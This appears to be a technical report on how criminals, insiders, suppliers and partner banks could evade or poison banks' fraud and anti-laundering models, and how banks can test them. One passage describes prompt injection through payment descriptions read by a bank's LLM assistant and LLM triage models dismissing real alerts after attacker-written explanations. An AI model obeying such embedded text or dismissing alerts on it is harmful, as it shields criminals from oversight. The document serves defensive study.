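| Dishonest operator of a shared system | Learn about members' customers, or plant a blind spot | How updates are combined, which model goes out | The shared model, and updates unless masked | Its contract, or one administrator's job | Its own logs, members' copies of the model |

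### Criminals outside the bank

A card thief can learn about a fraud model by making payments and noting which ones go through. Lunghi and colleagues describe a brute-force version, in which the thief does this with many cards and the bank blocks some of them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to get past a classifier. Much of the research on these methods concerns images, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker. But if a bank blocked each card after five odd payments, 1,000 queries would use up 200 cards.

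The thief also can't change the account's history, which many of the model's features depend on. But a thief who has taken over somebody's online banking can read that history and imitate it.

Real attackers may not bother with algorithms. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 deliberate attempts at evasion, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image. A bank's first tests should therefore include easy changes that a person would think of, as well as the optimised attacks in the experiments on evasion.

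A laundering network has more time and owns the accounts it uses, so it can give them whatever history it likes. Whether it could poison a model is disputed. Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom worked at the payments company Worldline, think fraudsters would find it extremely hard to inject enough transactions, even if they worked in parallel, because production systems handle so many each day.

That argument is strong for attacks meant to ruin the whole model but weaker for attacks on one kind of payment. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a subpopulation, or group of similar records. The number of poisoned records these attacks need grows with the size of the group. Suppose a bank trains on 30 million payments, and a network contributes 3,000 of them, or 0.01%. If all 3,000 follow an unusual pattern that the network wants the model to trust, and only 2,000 genuine payments do, the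 network has supplied 60% of the examples of that pattern. The network would still have to find a pattern that is rare among honest customers and useful for moving money.

### Insiders and suppliers

An analyst who closes alerts needs no technical skill to poison an AML model, because the analyst's decisions become its training labels. Suppose a bank's analysts decide 10,000 alerts a year, and one of them is bribed to dismiss 20 alerts about a particular network. That is 0.2% of the decisions, too few to move the bank's averages. But if only 25 alerts that year showed the network's pattern, 20 of the 25 examples used to train the next model on that pattern would have false labels. The analyst may intend only to protect a client and never think about the model.

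A corrupt analyst leaves a better record than most attackers, because case systems normally store who closed each alert and when. The bank can compare the analyst's decisions with colleagues' decisions on similar cases, though the analyst can make this harder by writing a plausible explanation each time.

A supplier can damage a model in ways the bank is unlikely to detect. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a supplier manipulates the random numbers used to train a neural network and so lowers precision or recall for chosen classes. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this attack, because the data is unaltered. They call protection against poisoned components "a critical open problem", partly because the randomness in training makes it hard to verify that the code did what it should. A supplier with many clients could also introduce the same weakness into all of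 their models.

### Members and operators of a shared system

A malicious or hacked partner bank could send corrupted updates to the shared model. A hacked bank seems more plausible, since few banks would risk their licence to help a launderer. Zeng and colleagues describe a participant that lowers the model's recall for certain transactions, creating a "safe passage" for laundering.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker usually has to control a large percentage of the participants to degrade a shared model's overall performance, but may be able to plant a targeted error by compromising just one. The first requirement protects a small group of banks less than it protects a federation of mobile phones, which may have thousands of members. One bank in a group of five is already 20% of the participants.

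Zeng and colleagues expect backdoors to persist after the malicious participant leaves, but Vassilev and colleagues report that most fade unless the compromised participant keeps taking part. They add that attackers can make backdoors last longer by placing them in parameters the model rarely uses. If backdoors usually fade, an attacker has to keep sending corrupted updates, and each update is another chance to detect the attack.

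The operator of a shared system decides how to combine the updates and which model to send back. The nearest case in the NIST taxonomy is outsourced training, where a cloud service or other contractor can plant a backdoor by altering the design of the model. An operator could also send different models to different banks, which the banks could discover by comparing their copies if they kept them. A single administrator with enough access could do the same things without the operator's management knowing.

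### Whom secrecy helps

Banks often defend secrecy as a security measure, which is a reasonable argument when the attacker is an outsider. A surrogate model lets an attacker test thousands of payments in private and send only the promising ones. To build a good surrogate, the attacker needs realistic records, a fair idea of the features, and either labels or outputs from the real model. Bank transactions with reliable fraud labels are much harder to get than photographs, which someone attacking an image classifier can download by the million.

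AML secrecy also limits the feedback an attacker gets. Unlike a card thief, a launderer whose transfer triggers an alert usually hears nothing, because telling them could count as tipping off. If the bank asks about the source of the money or closes the account two months later, the launderer has to guess which of many transfers caused it.

This protection is limited because attacks built against one model often work against another, and attackers can train several substitutes without querying the target. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such transfer attacks undermine the assumption that keeping a model's parameters secret protects it. But attackers still need data to train their substitutes, so keeping training records secret probably protects a bank more than hiding the type of model.

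The same secrecy makes it harder for defenders to trace a bad record or compare it with others. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces an attack noticed while the model is in use back to the training records that caused it. An investigator can't do this without access to those records, and one bank's records show only part of a laundering route, while the laundering network knows all of it.

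Secrecy helps defenders more than it harms them when the attacker is a fraudster using stolen accounts, because this attacker depends on guessing and the bank can usually investigate with its own records and the victims' complaints. It does more harm than good against the insider, the supplier, the partner bank and the operator, because each already has much of the knowledge that secrecy withholds from outsiders. An insider benefits when few people are allowed to review dismissed alerts, and a supplier benefits when its contract keeps the code closed. Masking the members' updates limits what a dishonest operator can learn about their customers, but it also hides any corrupted update that a partner bank sends.

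Secrecy probably helps a bank against evasion by a laundering network, because it makes it harder for the network to design transfers that evade the model. But it probably also makes poisoning harder to defend against. Poisoning needs less knowledge of the model, since the network can repeat a pattern for months, and a defender would often need records from several banks to recognise it. A bank could keep most of the benefit of secrecy by hiding features and thresholds from outsiders while giving at least one independent person inside the bank access to everything.

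### Whether launderers know the alert thresholds

*Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) used transactions at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients where Jensen worked, to test whether the bank's confidential alert thresholds had leaked. Like many banks, Spar Nord raises some alerts when a transaction exceeds one of these thresholds. A launderer who knew a threshold would want to split larger sums into pieces just below it, a practice called smurfing. Much smaller pieces would also avoid these alerts, but would take more transactions and effort.

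Widespread smurfing should therefore leave too many transactions just below the threshold and too few above it. The researchers sorted transactions into bands by the logarithm of their size and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold. The curve estimated what the bands near it would contain if nobody were smurfing. They then calculated

ζ = (observed − expected share below the threshold) + (expected − observed share above it).

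If the curve predicts 2.0% of transactions in the band below and 1.8% in the band above, but the actual shares are 2.3% and 1.6%, ζ is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 percentage points. To allow for chance, the researchers resampled the data 10,000 times and counted a result as evidence of smurfing only if the lower confidence limit was above zero.

They first tried the method on simulated data. When they split about 250 transactions in a set of 50,000, it detected the smurfing under every setting they tried. When they split 49, it found nothing. In a set of 250,000, it detected about 250 split transactions under two of three settings.

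The real data covered two types of transaction in 2019, with about 50,000 and 250,000 records. Four of the five estimates were negative. The fifth was 0.12%, but its lower limit of −0.01% was slightly too low for it to count as evidence. The bank later switched off the threshold for the smaller set, and there was no significant change between the month before and the same period a year later (p = 0.26).

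Jensen and colleagues say that this result raises confidence but can't prove that the controls work. One estimate for the smaller set was −3.22%, whereas the same calculation on simulated data without smurfing gave −0.46%, so the curve apparently fitted the real transactions worse. Splitting 0.5% of the simulated transactions raised the estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the error could have hidden a similar amount of real smurfing. The before-and-after comparison is not very sensitive either. With roughly 4,000 transactions in each month, the two distributions would have to differ by about 3 percentage points for it to detect a change. It would also miss launderers who knew the threshold but not that the bank had dropped it.

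Outsiders can't settle the question because the paper withholds the thresholds, the transaction types and all plots of the real data to avoid helping criminals. The paper also tests knowledge of fixed amounts, whereas a machine-learning model weighs many features together, so launderers who had learned to evade one might not cluster below any single amount.

### Complicit staff and the missing poisoning cases

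The evidence that bank staff help criminals is firmer. Jensen and colleagues cite three cases. A US jury convicted Roger Ng, a former Goldman Sachs banker, in 2022 over the looting of a Malaysian state fund. A Wells Fargo personal banker pleaded guilty to money-laundering charges in 2019. Journalists reported in 2022 on a "contract factory" at Danske Bank's Estonian branch. Jensen and colleagues use these cases to argue that insiders could leak thresholds, but do not describe anyone dismissing alerts to corrupt a model. The cases justify including an insider in the threat model, but do not show how often analysts sell decisions.

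There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of poisoning against a bank's fraud or AML model. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter, and VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. All three systems learned continuously from material that outsiders sent them. The banks at the ECB workshops did not let their models learn this way, which makes a similar quick attack harder.

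A web article, *Understanding Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Machine Learning*, describes an attack on a Microsoft fraud-detection system in March 2024, with 340,000 poisoned records and $12 million in losses. The article cites no source for the story, and the NIST list, published a year later, does not include it. The claimed fall in accuracy from 94% to 67% is also odd, because missed fraud barely affects accuracy. A fall that large would mean a very large number of false alerts, unless the writer meant recall. A bank should not treat the story as a precedent.

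The lack of public cases is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. A bank might never notice that its model had learned to miss one laundering pattern, or might blame ordinary labelling mistakes. If it did recognise an attack, it would have reasons not to disclose it, including damage to its reputation, the risk of teaching others the method, and SAR confidentiality.

Suppose, for illustration, that a bank notices one attack in ten, recognises half of those as deliberate, and publicly discloses one in ten of the attacks it recognises. The chance that any given attack becomes public is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. If ten attacks took place, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.995^10, or about 95%. With a hundred attacks, it would still be about 61%.

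Large, crude attacks would be harder to hide, since prosecutors and journalists have exposed other misconduct that banks did not announce. A simpler explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that a criminal who can recruit account holders or bribe an employee may not need to retrain a bank's model.

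## Testing whether transactions can be altered to escape detection

To learn how easily criminals could evade its fraud model, a bank can take frauds that the model catches, alter them as a criminal might, and count how many then pass. Most tools for this come from research on images, where an attacker can change every pixel a little and try again as often as they like. Someone making a payment has far less freedom, so a test that ignores these limits can count attacks that nobody could carry out.

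### Why image methods transfer poorly

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, applied a standard image attack to a public set of 284,807 European card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The attack works out, for each input, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the fraud score. It then shifts every input by the same amount ε in the helpful direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J),

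where J is the model's error and ∇J its slope with respect to each input. With ε = 2.2, the recall of a logistic regression fell from 92% to 56%.

A thief could not make these changes, because the publishers of the data had protected cardholders by replacing most of the original fields with 28 principal components, each a mixture of many fields. In the one fraud that the paper prints in full, the attack changed all 28 components by about 2.2 each, changed the time by 2.2 seconds and reduced the amount of 19.73 by 2.20. A change of that size is trivial for a time in seconds but large for a component that started at −0.15, and there may be no real payment with the resulting combination of values.

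Another oddity is that recall stopped falling when the researchers increased the step further, even though a longer step in the right direction always lowers a logistic regression's score. Some frauds may have stayed detectable only because the computed slope was too close to zero to register, which would make the model look safer than it is.

Even with the original fields, the values the attacker sets are not the ones the model scores. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, the attacker chooses only the amount and time of each transfer, because the money has to go to an account the attacker controls. The detectors score features computed from the victim's account history.

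Suppose an account has sent nine transfers this month, totalling €900, and a thief now sends €1,000. The model receives an amount of 1,000, a count of 10, a total of 1,900 and a mean of 190. An attack designed for images changes each of these values independently and may find that the fraud score drops if the total is 800. No payment can produce that combination, because a month's total cannot be smaller than one of the payments in it.

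Carminati and colleagues also applied three attack methods designed for images directly to the features, as if an insider could feed finished features into the bank's system. Two of the methods succeeded more than 98% of the time against the model they were tuned on, but only 16% of the resulting inputs also evaded another model.

### The test as an optimisation

A realistic test searches over raw payments and recomputes the features each time. Let r₀ be the original fraud, r the altered version, H the account's history, φ the calculation that turns both into features, and f the fraud score. The tester then looks for the r that will

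minimise f(φ(r, H))

subject to

r_i = r₀_i for every field i that the attacker cannot edit,

r ∈ P, the set of plausible payments,

v(r) ≥ v_min, the value the attacker wants to keep.

The attack succeeds if the score falls below the bank's alert threshold τ. The value needs a lower limit because otherwise the best solution is usually to steal almost nothing. If the thief splits the money into several payments, r becomes a list, and the tester has to update H after each payment because it changes the features of the next. The tester therefore needs the bank's feature calculations and an unbroken account history, which is not available if the account's pseudonym keeps changing.

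### Loan applications and purchase histories

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony (2021) made an early attempt to impose such limits in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. They presented their method as a test of fraud detection, but their detailed results concern 1,000 German loan applications, of which they treated the 300 rejected ones as fraud. They trained an XGBoost model that caught 82 of the rejected applications in the test data, a recall of 91%. They then ran three published attacks that require only the model's outputs.

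At first every attack failed. By default, the attack software treated any score below 0.5 as accepted and stopped searching there, but this model rejected anything above 0.192. Fraud models often have low thresholds because fraud is rare, so a tester who keeps the default could wrongly conclude that the model is secure. Once the researchers set the threshold to 0.192, all three attacks succeeded on every application.

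However, many of the altered applications were impossible. With one attack, 87% of the values were illegal for their field, such as a fraction in a yes-or-no field. The researchers forced each value to be legal and locked four of the 20 fields, including age and credit history. They also guessed which ten fields an analyst would check and penalized changes to those fields more heavily. With one attack, this penalty cut the number of changes to those fields from 592 to 214 across all the applications. Locking fields raised it to 228. The success rate stayed at 100% throughout.

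That figure depends on which fields the researchers allowed to change. In one successful case, they changed only the status of the applicant's current account, from a low balance to no account, and the risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127. The result shows how much the model relied on one field, but a lender could often check the account status, so a real applicant might not get away with the change.

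Cartella and colleagues also tuned 44 altered frauds on a surrogate model and submitted them to a production system whose purpose they kept confidential. The system scored 35 of them lower than the originals and automatically accepted six of the 44 (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 27%. Even the top of that range is far below the 100% they achieved against their own model.

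In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) studied neural networks that process a client's purchases in order. They used real records from three financial institutions, but the models predicted a client's age group, whether the client would leave, or whether they would default on a loan, rather than fraud. They trained the target model on 65% of the data and the attacker's substitute model on the other 35%.

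Their most realistic attacks only add purchases to the end of a client's history, since nobody can rewrite past ones. Adding two purchases changed the model's prediction for 88% of clients in one of the two age data sets and for 45% in the data on departing clients. In the loan default data, where histories averaged 268 purchases, adding six changed 56% of the predictions. The size of the added purchases made no consistent difference in the data set where the researchers varied it, so cheap ones would work.

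The attack worked better when the attacker knew the type of model. In the same age data set, four added purchases changed 81% of the answers when the substitute and target had the same design, and 20% when their designs differed. Age groups are also an easy target, because the model was right only about two-thirds of the time before the attack and any wrong group counted as a success, whereas a fraudster needs one particular error.

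### Learning from declined payments

A thief with stolen cards may have no data set or substitute model, only the bank's response to each payment. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulates this attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The paper divides a payment's features into three groups: those the attacker controls, such as the amount; those the attacker knows but cannot change; and those the attacker cannot see, such as the card's past payments. The program proposes values for the first group and receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 otherwise. It gradually shifts towards values that pass.

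Each trial is a real fraud in which the attacker may lose a card, so the program has to balance trying new patterns against using one that already works.

For comparison, the researchers simulated a mimic, an attacker that copies the general pattern of 1,000 genuine payments. Both attackers faced a detector that combined a machine-learning model with a rule rejecting extreme values. The results below are for synthetic card data, where neither attacker could see or control the histories of the card and the shop's terminal.

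| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on ordinary fraud | 82% | 81% |
| Mimic's best success rate | 26% | 33% |
| FRAUD-RLA, first 300 frauds | 24% | 80% |
| FRAUD-RLA, first 1,000 frauds | 25% | 93% |
| FRAUD-RLA, first 4,000 frauds | 28% | 97% |

A bank that compared only recall would consider the two models equal. The attack gained relatively little against the random forest because that model already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, but it made the neural network almost useless.

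Random forests did worse on the public card data that Fok and colleagues also used. With a quarter of the features fixed and half hidden, FRAUD-RLA succeeded in 64% of its first 4,000 frauds. But the researchers chose at random which features the attacker controlled, and most of these features are principal components, so the results on synthetic data better indicate what a thief could do.

Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not ready for use against a real bank. It does not handle categories such as type of shop, it receives an immediate answer to each attempted payment, and it ignores limits on how often a card can be used. If a bank allowed a payment but blocked the card the next day, the program would receive a false reward. The data also contained equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. A model trained on such data can raise far more alerts than a bank could handle, so a real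 detector might miss more of these frauds.

Researchers disagree about whether the attacker must also fool people. Cartella and colleagues try to keep altered fields inconspicuous because many systems include a human check. The FRAUD-RLA paper argues that investigators see only the few payments the system flags, so a fraud that passes the system doesn't need to look inconspicuous. That is the better assumption for most card payments, and a tester who permits only small changes may underestimate what an attacker can do. Looking inconspicuous matters more in AML, where an analyst reads every alert.

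### What a real fraudster could know

| Study | What the attacker has | What the attacker changes | Could a real fraudster do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fok and colleagues | The whole model | Every input | An insider could get the model, but nobody could make the changes |
| Cartella and colleagues | The training data | Editable fields | Only after a leak or with an insider's help |
| Fursov and colleagues | Labelled records of similar clients | New purchases | The purchases are easy, the records hard to get |
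| Carminati and colleagues, black-box test | An old data set from the bank and a month of the victim's payments | Amount and time | The history is within reach, the data set much less so |
| Lunghi and colleagues, FRAUD-RLA | The bank's answer to each payment | The payment's own fields | Yes, with enough stolen cards |

Carminati and colleagues' attacker needs to see a month of the customer's payments, about 18 on average for the more active customers. Someone who has hijacked the customer's banking app can see these payments, but someone who has only copied a card cannot. A bank that offers both cards and online transfers should therefore test against both kinds of attacker.

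The table does not cover attacks by money launderers, which researchers usually test against models of whole account networks. Launderers control the history of their own accounts, so tests of attacks by card thieves probably understate what launderers could do.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled altered inputs to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. A bank would generate evasive versions of known frauds, label them as fraud and retrain its model.

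The study on purchase histories gives the clearest evidence in the table on this defence. In it, Fursov and colleagues found that about 15,000 altered histories made a model resistant to most of their attacks. They showed this on the age data set, where 15,000 is more than three times the number of real clients in the model's training data. One attack, which replaces purchases with others drawn from a model of ordinary histories, still worked.

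They also trained a separate detector to recognise altered histories. It was at least 96% accurate against the attacks that add purchases, but only 42% to 66% accurate against the one that imitates ordinary histories, where guessing would give 50%. The difference probably comes from the variety of purchases. One of the easily detected attacks used only 8% of the available purchase types, while the imitating attack used 62%. The imitating attack is less of a threat to banks because it has to replace past purchases, and its accuracy advantage disappeared when it could only add new ones. Half of the histories in the test were attacks, so a much smaller share of the detector's alerts would be correct where attacks are rare.

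Lunghi and colleagues call adversarial training "a highly incomplete defense" in their earlier survey. It typically protects against the kinds of alteration used in training but may fail against others. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary payments. A bank can check for the first problem by leaving one kind of attack out of the training data and using it only in the final test. It can check for the second by comparing recall and false alerts on unaltered payments before and after retraining.

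Another option, which the FRAUD-RLA team was still researching, is to train a model to rely more on features that the attacker cannot see or control. Their published results give this mixed support. Against the random forest, the attack's success rate after 4,000 frauds was 75% when it controlled every feature and 28% when the histories were hidden. Against the neural network, hiding the histories did not reduce the success rate.

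### Words in the payment record

Some payments carry a message written by the payer. In *Towards Responsible AI for Financial Transactions*, Maree, Modal and Omlin (2022) examined a Norwegian bank's system for sorting customers' spending into categories such as groceries and transport. The system was 98% accurate and relied mainly on the transaction text. Replacing one keyword with a keyword from another category changed the system's classification of about 80% of transactions, and replacing several words changed it for about 90%.

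Maree and colleagues consider the risk low for purchases because the classifier is not meant to detect crime and shops rarely change the text that appears on a statement. They warn that the risk would matter if a bank used such a classifier to find fraud or laundering in transfers with free text. A tester can measure the exposure by altering only the message and recording how much the score changes.

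Language models create a different problem because they may treat text in a payment as an instruction. Blue41, a security company, demonstrated this on a European bank's customer assistant by sending a €0.02 transfer with instructions in the description. When the recipient asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and processed the instructions. The assistant did not review alerts, but a model that sorts AML alerts may read the same field.

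*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads transaction records, customer information and bank policy, then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating an alert. The model has to cite evidence for each claim, and further checks test whether its recommendation changes sensibly when a key fact changes. On synthetic data, 98% of its citations were valid. Requiring citations helps guard against invented facts, but a valid citation can still point to an explanation that a launderer wrote.

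Better evidence of the danger comes from computer security, where language models already sort alerts about break-ins. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large technology company and found that a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks. It removed more of the real attacks when attackers wrote innocent explanations into fields they controlled, even though it had been instructed not to trust text in those fields.

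Fixed limits on which alerts the model could close worked better. In Canale's final design, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it was highly confident. In three simulations, it closed none of the 25 real attacks it was left to judge, but in three new simulations it closed four. A bank could do the same by deciding in advance which AML alerts a model may never dismiss. It should also use a copy of the system to test the model with misleading text in every field that customers can write in.

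### Choosing the attacker, the attempts and the measure of loss

A tester has to decide how much the simulated attacker knows. Carminati and colleagues compared four levels of knowledge, using real transfers from a banking group with synthetic frauds added. The attacker built a surrogate model and sent only payments that it accepted. Giving the attacker the bank's training data or its feature list made little difference. Against the neural network, in attacks of up to ten transfers of €10,000 per victim, the evasion rate was 89% for the black-box attacker, 88% with the training data and 85% with the features. With full knowledge, the evasion rate was 100% against every detector. If time is short, a bank could test only the black-box attacker as a realistic case and the white-box attacker, who has full knowledge, as the worst case.

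A tester should report how often an attack succeeds after different numbers of attempts, including small ones, and count the failures along the way. In the synthetic FRAUD-RLA test, about 60 of the first 300 frauds failed against the neural network and 228 against the random forest. If the bank blocks a card after each failure, the attack on the random forest uses up almost four times as many cards.

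Which model looks best can depend on how loss is measured. The table shows Carminati and colleagues' black-box results for the attacks of up to ten €10,000 transfers. Each detector could flag about 1% of transactions. "Active learning" is a system that combines a search for unusual payments with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback, and "Banksealer" is the system the bank was using.

| Detector | Recall on ordinary fraud | Average evasion rate per victim | Money lost |
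|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 60% | €2.72m |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 84% | €5.11m |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 71% | €2.33m |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 89% | €6.36m |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 99% | €7.87m |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 81% | €5.72m |

The random forest had the best recall and the lowest evasion rate, but active learning lost less money. Banksealer, which caught only 11.5% of ordinary frauds, lost less money than the neural network, which caught 86.7%.

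Every transfer in this test was worth the same amount, so the evasion rate and the money lost disagree because of how the rate was averaged. It is the average of the victims' individual rates, so a victim of one attempted transfer counts as much as a victim of ten. Suppose a thief attempts one transfer from Anna's account and nine from Ben's, each worth €10,000. A detector that misses Anna's transfer and three of Ben's has an average evasion rate of 67% and lets the thief take €40,000. A detector that catches Anna's transfer but misses all of Ben's has a lower rate, 50%, but lets the thief take €90,000.

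With full knowledge, the attacker evaded every detector every time, but the losses ranged from €3.52 million to €15.83 million. Stricter detectors left the attacker fewer transfers that would pass, an advantage the evasion rate does not measure. These totals may be too high for a real bank, which could freeze an account at the first alert. The formula counts every missed transfer, even if the detector flagged another from the same account.

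When frauds differ in size, a model with higher recall can lose more money, even without any averaging. Suppose a test contains 90 frauds of €100 and ten of €5,000. A model that catches all the small frauds and none of the large ones has a recall of 90% and loses €50,000. A model that catches all the large frauds and half of the small ones has a recall of 55% and loses €4,500.

A tester could measure how much money a simulated laundering network moves before an analyst reports it. Losses are the wrong measure for laundering, since the bank itself may lose nothing.

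## Testing what happens when missed fraud enters the training data

An evasion test ends when a fraud gets past the model. In a bank, the missed fraud then enters the training data labelled as genuine unless somebody complains. After the next retraining, the model scores similar frauds as slightly more normal, so a thief can try to steal slightly more without accessing the bank's database or changing a label.

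Most experiments on missed fraud entering the training data come from the Politecnico di Milano. The harm depends on how much of the data the thief supplies and whether anyone corrects the labels.

### A detector that raises its own limit

Suppose a detector blocks any transfer larger than twice the mean of an account's last ten accepted transfers. All ten were for €100, so the limit is €200. A thief who controls the account sends €200, and this replaces one of the €100 transfers in the mean. The thief then keeps sending as much as the limit allows.

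| Theft | Amount accepted | Mean of the last ten | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | €100 | €200 |
| First | €200 | €110 | €220 |
| Second | €220 | €122 | €244 |
| Third | €244 | €136.40 | €272.80 |

Three thefts raise the limit from €200 to about €273. Each one widens the gap between the limit and €100 by a fifth, so after n thefts, up to the tenth, the limit is

100 + 100 · 1.2ⁿ.

Ten thefts in a row would raise it to about €719.

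The account holder's own payments of €100 hold the limit down. If thefts make up a steady share s of the last ten transfers, and s is below one half, the limit levels off at

200 · (1 − s) / (1 − 2s).

The limit stops rising at €225 if one transfer in ten is a theft, €267 if two in ten are, and €600 if four in ten are. If half or more of the transfers are thefts, it keeps rising indefinitely.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves similar results for a detector that averages its data points and flags anything beyond a fixed distance from the average. The attacker can add records but not edit existing ones. If the detector keeps only a fixed number of points, the number the attacker must add is proportional to how far the average has to move. If it keeps every point, each new one moves the average less, and the number needed grows exponentially.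 Starting from 1,000 points, moving the average by three times the flagging distance takes about 3,000 added points in the first case and 19,000 in the second. But a detector that keeps every point also adapts slowly when customers change their habits. Kloft and Laskov also found that capping the attacker's share of the data strictly limits how far the average can move, as in the toy example.

Unlike the toy detector, a bank's model has no single limit. It learns from all customers' transfers, across dozens of features, and changes only when the bank retrains it. One thief's transfers are a tiny part of that data. But many of the features describe one customer's recent history, and these behave like the toy detector, because an accepted theft raises the customer's recent total before any retraining.

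### Theft from thirty simulated victims

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated the loop with real transfers from an Italian bank. One data set has 588,211 transfers from 2012–13, and the other has 475,767 from 2014–15. The researchers had only 627 real frauds, all in the later set, so they added synthetic ones until fraud made up about 1% of each set.

They trained six detectors on the later set, and the simulated thief trained a surrogate model on the earlier set. For each victim, the thief studies past transfers and drafts new ones of a plausible size and time. The thief submits only the drafts that the surrogate accepts, and lowers the amount of the others until they pass or are too small to be worth stealing. Then the thief waits for the bank to retrain and tries to steal more. If the bank flags even one transfer, it protects that victim for the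 rest of the attack.

Each attack had 30 victims and lasted two months, and the bank retrained either weekly or fortnightly. The researchers ran every attack three times and averaged the results. They gave the thief three levels of knowledge:

- The black-box thief knows only some of the victims' past transfers.
- The grey-box thief also knows the features and the retraining schedule.
- The white-box thief knows everything and has an exact copy of the detector.

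No detector caught the white-box thief, because the thief could use a copy of the detector to check in advance which transfers would pass. With retraining every two weeks, this thief stole between €213,026 and €1,029,231, depending on the detector and how aggressively the amounts rose.

With less knowledge, the thief's surrogate rejected about nine drafts in ten, and the bank's detectors accepted 49% to 83% of the transfers the thief submitted. The bank eventually protected 55% to 91% of victims according to the paper's summary, although the detailed results go down to 53%. The thief still stole an average of €41,995 to €388,342, because detection often came late. The median time from the start of the attack to a detected fraud ranged from about three to 16 days. As in Carminati and colleagues' evasion tests, grey-box knowledge gave no consistent advantage over black-box knowledge, so hiding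 the feature list would not have helped these detectors much.

### Separating retraining from a changed history

In the attacks with limited knowledge, the amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. The researchers programmed the thief to try for more in each round, so this growth does not prove that the models had learned to accept larger thefts. The accepted frauds made up 0.011% to 0.024% of all transactions, or roughly 55 to 114 transfers, and it is unclear how much so few records could change a model trained on hundreds of thousands.

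The thefts could change a victim's history much more. The average customer in the later data set made about eight transfers in four months, so a few thefts could dominate an account's recent record. The detectors' features included the customer's total over the past week and the sums recently sent to the same recipient. Losses might therefore have been nearly as large without retraining, but the experiment did not include a model that was never retrained.

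In the Milan thesis *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura tested attacks on 15 customers of the same bank against eight detectors. The thief gradually raised the number and size of the transfers, and could also imitate the victim's internet address and other connection details. The table gives the total stolen from the 11 domestic victims in eight weeks, as a range across the detectors.

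| Thief's knowledge | Bank retrains weekly | Bank retrains fortnightly |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | €5.6m–€11.3m | €1.0m–€2.7m |
| Grey-box | €1.0m–€2.3m | €1.0m–€1.5m |
| Black-box | €0.5m–€1.7m | €0.5m–€1.7m |

Ventura attributes the higher white-box losses to faster poisoning under weekly retraining, but the thief's pace probably explains much of the difference in the first row. The white-box and grey-box thieves matched their pace to the bank's schedule, so weekly retraining also gave them twice as many rounds to raise the amounts. The black-box thief did not know the schedule and always worked at a weekly pace. Against that thief, losses under the two schedules were within about 16% of each other for every detector.

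Paladini and colleagues also found no substantial difference between the two schedules overall. Only their neural network differed substantially, losing almost twice as much to the white-box thief under weekly retraining. A bank that retrained less often would be slower to learn about new kinds of fraud, and these results give it little reason to accept that delay.

A bank could separate the two effects by running the same simulated attack four times on a copy of its system, retraining the model in two runs and freezing it in the other two. In each pair, one run would include missed frauds in the customers' histories and the other would exclude them. If losses fall only when the histories exclude missed frauds, correcting the retraining labels will not solve the problem.

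### Why outlier filters miss these records

A common defence against poisoning is to remove unusual records before training. Paladini and colleagues tried two filters. One measures how far each record is from a sample of others. The other uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary records and so rebuilds unusual ones badly.

The table shows the average amount stolen, in thousands of euros, in the black-box attacks with retraining every two weeks. "SVM" is a support vector machine, an older method that here separates fraud from genuine payments with a straight boundary. The last column shows results for the researchers' own defence, which trains the detector on simulated frauds.

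| Detector | False-positive rate before any defence | No defence | Distance filter | Autoencoder filter | Simulated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 53 | 56 | 62 | 49 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 55 | 68 | 80 | 4 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 187 | 243 | 178 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 256 | 250 | 289 | 63 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 267 | 297 | 228 | 114 |
| SVM | 4.4% | 291 | 322 | 236 | 25 |

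Losses rose in eight of the 12 cases with a filter. The researchers think that the filters had no real effect and that the changes came from the random choice of victims. Some of those changes exceed 20%, so the small improvement for active learning in the last column may also be due to chance.

The filters fail because the thief copies the victim's habits. Suppose a customer's transfers average €200 with a standard deviation of €100, and a filter removes anything more than three standard deviations above the average. It removes transfers over €500 but leaves a €300 theft in the training data. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a filter strict enough to remove the theft would also remove about one genuine transfer in six.

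The bank's detector has also examined every record before it reaches the filter. It blocked the frauds that looked unusual, so the frauds labelled genuine in the training data are the ones that looked normal. A second search for unusual records is unlikely to find them unless it uses information the detector lacked.

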